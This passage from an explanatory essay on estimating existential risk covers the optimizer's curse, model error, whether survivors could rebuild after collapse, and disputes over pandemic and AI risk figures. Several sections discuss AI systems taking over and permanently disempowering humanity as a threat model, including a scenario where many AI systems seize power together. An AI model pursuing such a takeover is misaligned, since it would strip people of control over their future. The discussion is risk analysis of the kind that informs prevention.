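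The curse is worst for the most speculative hazards. In another simulation, titotal gave the well-understood half of the threats errors with a σ of 1 and the speculative half errors with a σ of 2. The top speculative threat typically appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal says that someone much less certain about AI could reasonably reverse that order, but doesn't claim that Ord's order is wrong.

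Correcting downward is well supported, since anyone who picks the highest of many uncertain figures should expect it to be too high. The size of the correction, a factor of 50,000, is much less well supported because it comes from uncheckable assumptions about hazards.

### Model error

Very low estimates are vulnerable to a different mistake, which is that the argument behind them may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem using the safety of particle colliders as an example. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

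P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A calculation normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of an event X if the argument A is sound. An argument can fail because the theory is false, the model leaves something out or the arithmetic is wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would not react.

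In the engineered pathogens example, a 1 per cent chance that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory method was badly wrong raised the estimated risk fivefold. The effect can be much larger when the original estimate is smaller. Someone whose argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound can justify an estimate of one in a billion only by believing that the risk is no more than one in a million even if the argument fails.

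P(X|not A) is hard to choose. A flawed argument that people would survive doesn't mean that they would die, so the number has to come from other evidence. For asteroids, that evidence is good, because humanity's long survival makes a risk above 1 in 870 a century unlikely even if astronomers' calculations are badly wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they are, and the risk in that case is 1 in 870, the overall estimate rises only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 47,000. Engineered pathogens and AI have no comparable record, so very low estimates for them need much stronger arguments.

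The same formula also limits high estimates that depend on a single argument. Someone might think that MIRI's case, if sound, makes extinction 95 per cent likely, but give it only a 20 per cent chance of being sound and put the risk at 1 per cent otherwise. Their overall estimate should be

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 ≈ 0.20,

or about 20 per cent.

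## From extinction risk to existential risk

A catastrophe with survivors is still existential if civilisation never returns or people permanently lose control of their future. The chance that a given catastrophe turns out to be existential is therefore a sum:

P(existential) = P(extinction) + P(unrecoverable collapse) + P(permanent disempowerment) + P(any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential).

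Each term is conditional on the catastrophe having happened, and each outcome counts only once, so a collapse that eventually ends in extinction counts as extinction. Evidence that the last survivors are hard to kill lowers the first term, but its effect on the total depends on what happens to those survivors.

### Two worked totals

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Chance of the catastrophe | Share ending in extinction | Share ending in another permanent loss | Extinction risk | Existential risk |
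|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Permanent AI takeover, often fatal | 10% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Permanent AI takeover, rarely fatal | 10% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% | 10% |

In the pandemic case, humanity recovers 97 times out of 100. Existential risk is three times extinction risk because unrecoverable collapse is twice as likely as extinction. If someone proved that a pandemic could never kill everyone, extinction risk would fall to zero. Existential risk would fall only from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent, even if humanity rebuilt in every case where it would otherwise have died out. If the survivors in those cases lived at subsistence level for ever, it would stay at 0.03 per cent.

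In the AI takeover scenario, reducing the share of cases that end in extinction from half to a twentieth cuts extinction risk tenfold. Existential risk stays the same, because the takeover is assumed to be permanent and any survivors would be permanently disempowered. A sceptic who won the arguments about remote islands and robot factories would still not lower existential risk. To do that, they would have to show that a takeover is unlikely, that it would not last, or that people could still have a very good future under it.

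In the discussion of Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), William MacAskill gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving beyond 2100 if AI disempowers it, and perhaps 80 per cent or more. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of takeover would mean about a 2 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. He estimates that today's whole civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and thinks a few AI systems might keep some people alive out of nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise made to human helpers.

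One commenter replied that there are quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Another largely agreed with MacAskill but expected the death toll to be either below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent. MacAskill also thinks that in most cases people would feel fairly content about losing control. If some of those futures were good enough to fulfil most of humanity's potential, they would not be existential catastrophes, and the 10 per cent in the table would be too high.

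### Would survivors rebuild?

For pandemics, wars and other disasters that leave a small number of people alive and free, the total existential risk depends on whether civilization recovers. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, looked only at the first generation after a collapse and left out centuries of stagnation, a second catastrophe and lasting dystopia. She discussed stagnation in a separate draft. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and posted it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

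Rodriguez assumed the worst plausible starting point, in which people have lost both industry and farming. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate allows it, because people invented it independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Industry is harder to predict, since the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It may have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. But Rome and Song dynasty China may each have come close to industrialising. A second independent case was also unlikely once Britain had industrialised, because other countries could copy it.

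Survivors would have a great advantage over their ancestors because the knowledge they needed would already be written down. There are about 2.6 million libraries in the world, and Rodriguez counts roughly 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in those regions could last for centuries. Without written instructions, people have lost important skills even with examples in front of them. Europeans largely stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon was still standing, and the inhabitants of one group of Pacific islands forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Rodriguez accepts that some practical skills in medicine and science would be hard to learn from books, and that small groups tend to lose knowledge because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers.

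People who expect humanity to recover from a collapse disagree about fuel. The video channel A Happier World summarises the chapter on collapse in MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*. According to the summary, if 99 per cent of people died, the remaining 80 million, as many as were alive in 2500 BC, would probably rebuild, though it might take centuries. But they would probably need coal, and easily reached coal is disappearing fast. Without it, the survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise, which gives governments an extra reason to close coal power stations soon.

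Rodriguez is less worried. A single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Great Britain's output in 1850, and surface mining doesn't require very advanced technology. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood and get electricity by fitting generators to windmills. One converted traditional windmill produced more than 50,000 kilowatt hours a year, over half of an average American's total energy use. The mine's output shows that enough coal is accessible today, but not that enough would remain if the collapse came after another century of mining, which is MacAskill's concern. Rodriguez doubts there would be enough for several collapses in a row.

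Farmland is a smaller problem if the weather is tolerable. People could take seeds from seed vaults, rotate crops and make fertiliser from manure, wood ash and crushed bones. Rodriguez estimates that one farm worker using these methods well could feed five other people, who would be free to make tools, teach or mine. Phosphorus is the hardest nutrient to replace because rain washes much of it away, but she expects mineral deposits to last for centuries.

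She became more pessimistic after writing the draft because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Stored food and fishing might get people through a nuclear winter, which lasts for years, but people could not wait out warming that lasts this long. The most severe warming is unlikely on current forecasts, and farming would have to fail nearly everywhere to rule out recovery, but this is a more convincing route to permanent collapse than a shortage of books or coal.

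### How long recovery could take

Rodriguez's best guess is that farming societies would take about 10,000 years to industrialise if history ran again, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She divides these figures by 3 to 90 to account for everything survivors would inherit, which gives 100 to 3,700 years in the first case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the second.

Most of that factor comes from her assumption that surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, would make recovery five to ten times faster. She calls this assumption very speculative. Without it, her other assumptions give a factor of about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could take twice as long as the original development did.

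Florian Jehn, in *How long until recovery after collapse*, adds up the time past societies took to reach each stage of development. He allows roughly 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to established farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Industrialisation can be much faster. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it could learn from countries that had already industrialised, and after a global collapse there would be no such countries.

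Jehn bases his total on good conditions, including a warm and stable climate. He thinks survivors would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years, but he is quite uncertain whether they would get any further, because earlier generations have used up much of the accessible coal and metal. The shortage of metal may matter less than the shortage of coal, since abandoned cities would be full of scrap. He also cites a study of population declines over the past 30,000 years, which found that societies with more frequent setbacks recovered faster, but modern societies have had very few setbacks of that kind.

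Slow recovery is dangerous if something kills the survivors while they wait. Suppose that recovery takes T years on average, that it is equally likely to come in any year, and that the annual risk of natural extinction is m. The chance that recovery comes first is

P(recovery before extinction) = 1 / (1 + mT).

Rodriguez takes m to be 1 in 870,000, the likely upper limit from the survival record of the genus *Homo*. With the longest of her times, 33,000 years, the formula gives a 96 per cent chance of recovery, close to the 97 per cent she reports. With the shortest, 100 years, it gives 99.99 per cent. If m is instead 1 in 14,000, the nearly certain upper limit for *Homo sapiens* alone, she finds that the chance could be as low as 32 per cent. The true natural risk is probably far below that limit, though.

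Her range of 97 to 99.99 per cent is the chance that humanity survives until it recovers, assuming that recovery comes eventually. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that a ruined climate or a lack of fuel would block recovery for ever, the 97 per cent would fall to about 87. Even if recovery took 8,500 years, as in Jehn's slowest case, natural hazards would have only about a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity first at Rodriguez's preferred rate. How long recovery takes therefore matters much less than whether anything could make it impossible.

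Survivors themselves could hinder recovery. A reader of Rodriguez's draft worried that competition after a collapse would kill the same kinds of people everywhere, including most of those who wanted to read books and rebuild, and that birth rates might stay below replacement. Yet the reader also thought she was too pessimistic about how long recovery would take, and expected survivors to regain technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years of most collapses. Others have wondered whether survivors of a disaster caused by technology would refuse to rebuild that technology. Rodriguez finds a permanent refusal implausible because every group would have to keep refusing for thousands of years, and any group that did rebuild would gain obvious benefits.

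Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but possible. In a comment on the video by A Happier World, he said a more important question is what kinds of politics and ethics would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. Rodriguez expects many present institutions to survive, but acknowledges that she may be overestimating this continuity.

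Accounting for Belfield's concern could noticeably raise the total existential risk from pandemics. If 1 per cent of recoveries led to a permanently terrible political system, that would add nearly 0.01 percentage points, about as much as extinction does.

### A dispute over two different outcomes

A critic of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* estimated the risk of extinction by an engineered pandemic in the next century from five conditions. He gave a 1 per cent chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction could exist at all, 10 per cent that making it would become feasible, and 20 per cent that someone would then make and release it. He put the chance that public health measures would fail in every major country at 10 per cent, and the chance that treatments and vaccines would come too late also at 10 per cent. Together these give

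0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.000002,

or 1 in 500,000. Ord's figure is 1 in 30, nearly 17,000 times as high.

One reader pointed out that Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse, while the critic estimated the risk of extinction. The reader did not think this explained much of the gap, partly because Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery. The arithmetic supports that view. Even if unrecoverable collapse were 100 times as likely as extinction, the critic's total would rise only to about 1 in 5,000, and Ord's would still be about 165 times as high. Most of their disagreement is about biology and human motives. But someone very pessimistic about recovery could accept the critic's extinction figure and still end up much closer to Ord on existential risk.

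For AI, the critic did count permanent domination as well as extinction. He gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at essentially everything within a century. He then gave a 10 per cent chance to each of three further steps: that AI would gain the power to take over, that it would have a reason to, and that the result would be one of these outcomes. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1 in 2,000, compared with Ord's 1 in 10.

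A defender of higher estimates gave probabilities of 80, 5, 30 and 99 per cent for the same four steps, which multiply to about 1.2 per cent, or 24 times the critic's figure. Their estimates for the last step alone differ by a factor of ten. The critic thought that an AI system's goals and beliefs could change over time, as people's do, so its rule might not last. The defender thought there was less than a 1 per cent chance that a system misaligned enough to subjugate people would later change in a way that freed them. They disagreed about whether a takeover would be permanent, and evidence about how hard it is to kill the last survivors could not settle that.

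The defender also thought the four steps left out a more likely route, in which many AI systems take power together, and put the risk from this route at about 8 per cent.

### What follows for priorities

Someone who gives great weight to future generations, as Derek Parfit did, will care a great deal about whether humanity could recover from near-extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that Parfit's argument gives the chances of recovery great practical importance, but that governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which nearly everyone is dead and their own country may no longer exist.

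If nearly all the value at stake lies in the long-run future, the expected harm from a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people is about equal to the harm from extinction multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers. Such a catastrophe is about one thirty-third as bad as extinction if that chance is 3 per cent, and half as bad if it is 50 per cent. Near-extinction could still deserve more attention than extinction, because it may be much more likely. If it were 100 times as likely, even a 3 per cent chance of no recovery would make it three times as important.

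This reasoning also favours different precautions. A shelter that keeps 500 people alive prevents extinction, but it prevents an existential catastrophe only if their descendants rebuild. Seed stores, printed manuals and unburned coal might help them rebuild. None of these would help under a permanent AI takeover, so the useful measures against that risk are those that prevent a takeover or keep it from becoming permanent.

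For people who care mainly about those alive today, recovery over thousands of years hardly matters. If the disease in the earlier pandemic example kills half the world's 8.2 billion people whenever it does not cause extinction, the expected number of deaths is 820,000 from extinction and about 41 million from all other outcomes. Extinction accounts for only 2 per cent of expected deaths, so their case for preventing the pandemic would be nearly as strong if extinction were impossible.

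Most measures that prevent such a pandemic serve both aims, so the two groups can often support the same policy. They are more likely to disagree about funding refuges, which would save very few people alive today. *Democratising Risk* recommends that the public help resolve such conflicts through deliberative democratic processes. Publishing separate estimates for mass death, extinction and permanent collapse would make that easier, because people could apply their own values to each estimate.

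Caring greatly about the future does not automatically make preventing extinction this century the top priority either. One commenter on Hutchinson's post argued that preventing extinction now has enormous long-term value only if the risk later falls and stays low. If humanity faced a 1 in 6 risk every century, it would survive on average for about five more full centuries, so avoiding extinction once would merely postpone it. At 1 in 10,000, the average would be about 10,000 centuries. Many people expect settling space to lower the risk, but the commenter noted that it might preserve bad values and institutions in the same way.

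### The shift since the 2010s

Hutchinson wrote in May 2026 that longtermists, who try to improve the very long-run future, had shifted their focus away from extinction over the previous few years. A decade earlier, they had very often worked on events that could kill everyone. By 2026, many worried more about outcomes they did not expect to cause extinction, such as a small group using AI to gain extreme power.

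The change puzzled her because extinction has a clear advantage as a target. It is plainly permanent, whereas most attempts to influence the distant future fade within years or centuries. She offered three reasons for the change. AI systems understood what people want better than many had expected, which made an AI with completely alien goals seem less likely. AI was also progressing fast enough to outpace governments, but slowly enough for some people to see what was coming and plan to seize control of it. And she thought American government was in a worse state than people had expected it to be when such powerful technology arrived.

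Part of the background to her argument is that extinction is hard to achieve. She considers humanity fairly resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people, so for many longtermists a hostile AI was by far the most likely cause of extinction. When that danger seemed to shrink, so did most of the total extinction risk. Of her reasons, this is the one that new evidence about how AI systems behave could most easily reverse.

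MacAskill went further in his reply. He argued that AI safety is mainly about who will guide the future, because an AI system that took over would still spread from Earth to the stars. Even if a biological catastrophe killed every human, he expects that another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. He therefore gives a less than 1 per cent chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50 per cent chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. The first figure excludes cases in which humans die out but AI or another species carries on, so it is not an estimate of human extinction. One reader asked whether that figure allowed for mirror bacteria, or for technologies of the next 75 years that might make the world much easier to destroy.

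MacAskill also reported a survey of 16 people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Asked where one more highly capable person should work, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. He stressed that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. The ranking does not show which danger they thought was largest, because an extra person can achieve more in a neglected field. MacAskill estimated that AI safety was receiving 10 to 100 times as much effort as the concentration of power.

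Some commenters doubted that the arguments had changed much. One suggested that concern about AI had spread to people who were never longtermists, and another that dangers short of extinction are easier for the public to accept. A third remembered more discussion of positive futures a decade earlier and thought the strong focus on extinction was itself recent.

Hutchinson shared some of this suspicion. The turmoil at OpenAI and political division in the United States had made abuse of power feel more urgent, and a broader coalition could unite against it, but neither is evidence that its effects would last for millions of years. A dictator made immortal by AI might hold power far longer than any in the past, but rapid technological change could also overturn the regime. She decided to give outcomes short of extinction somewhat more priority, though she worried that she was partly following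 the mood of the people around her.
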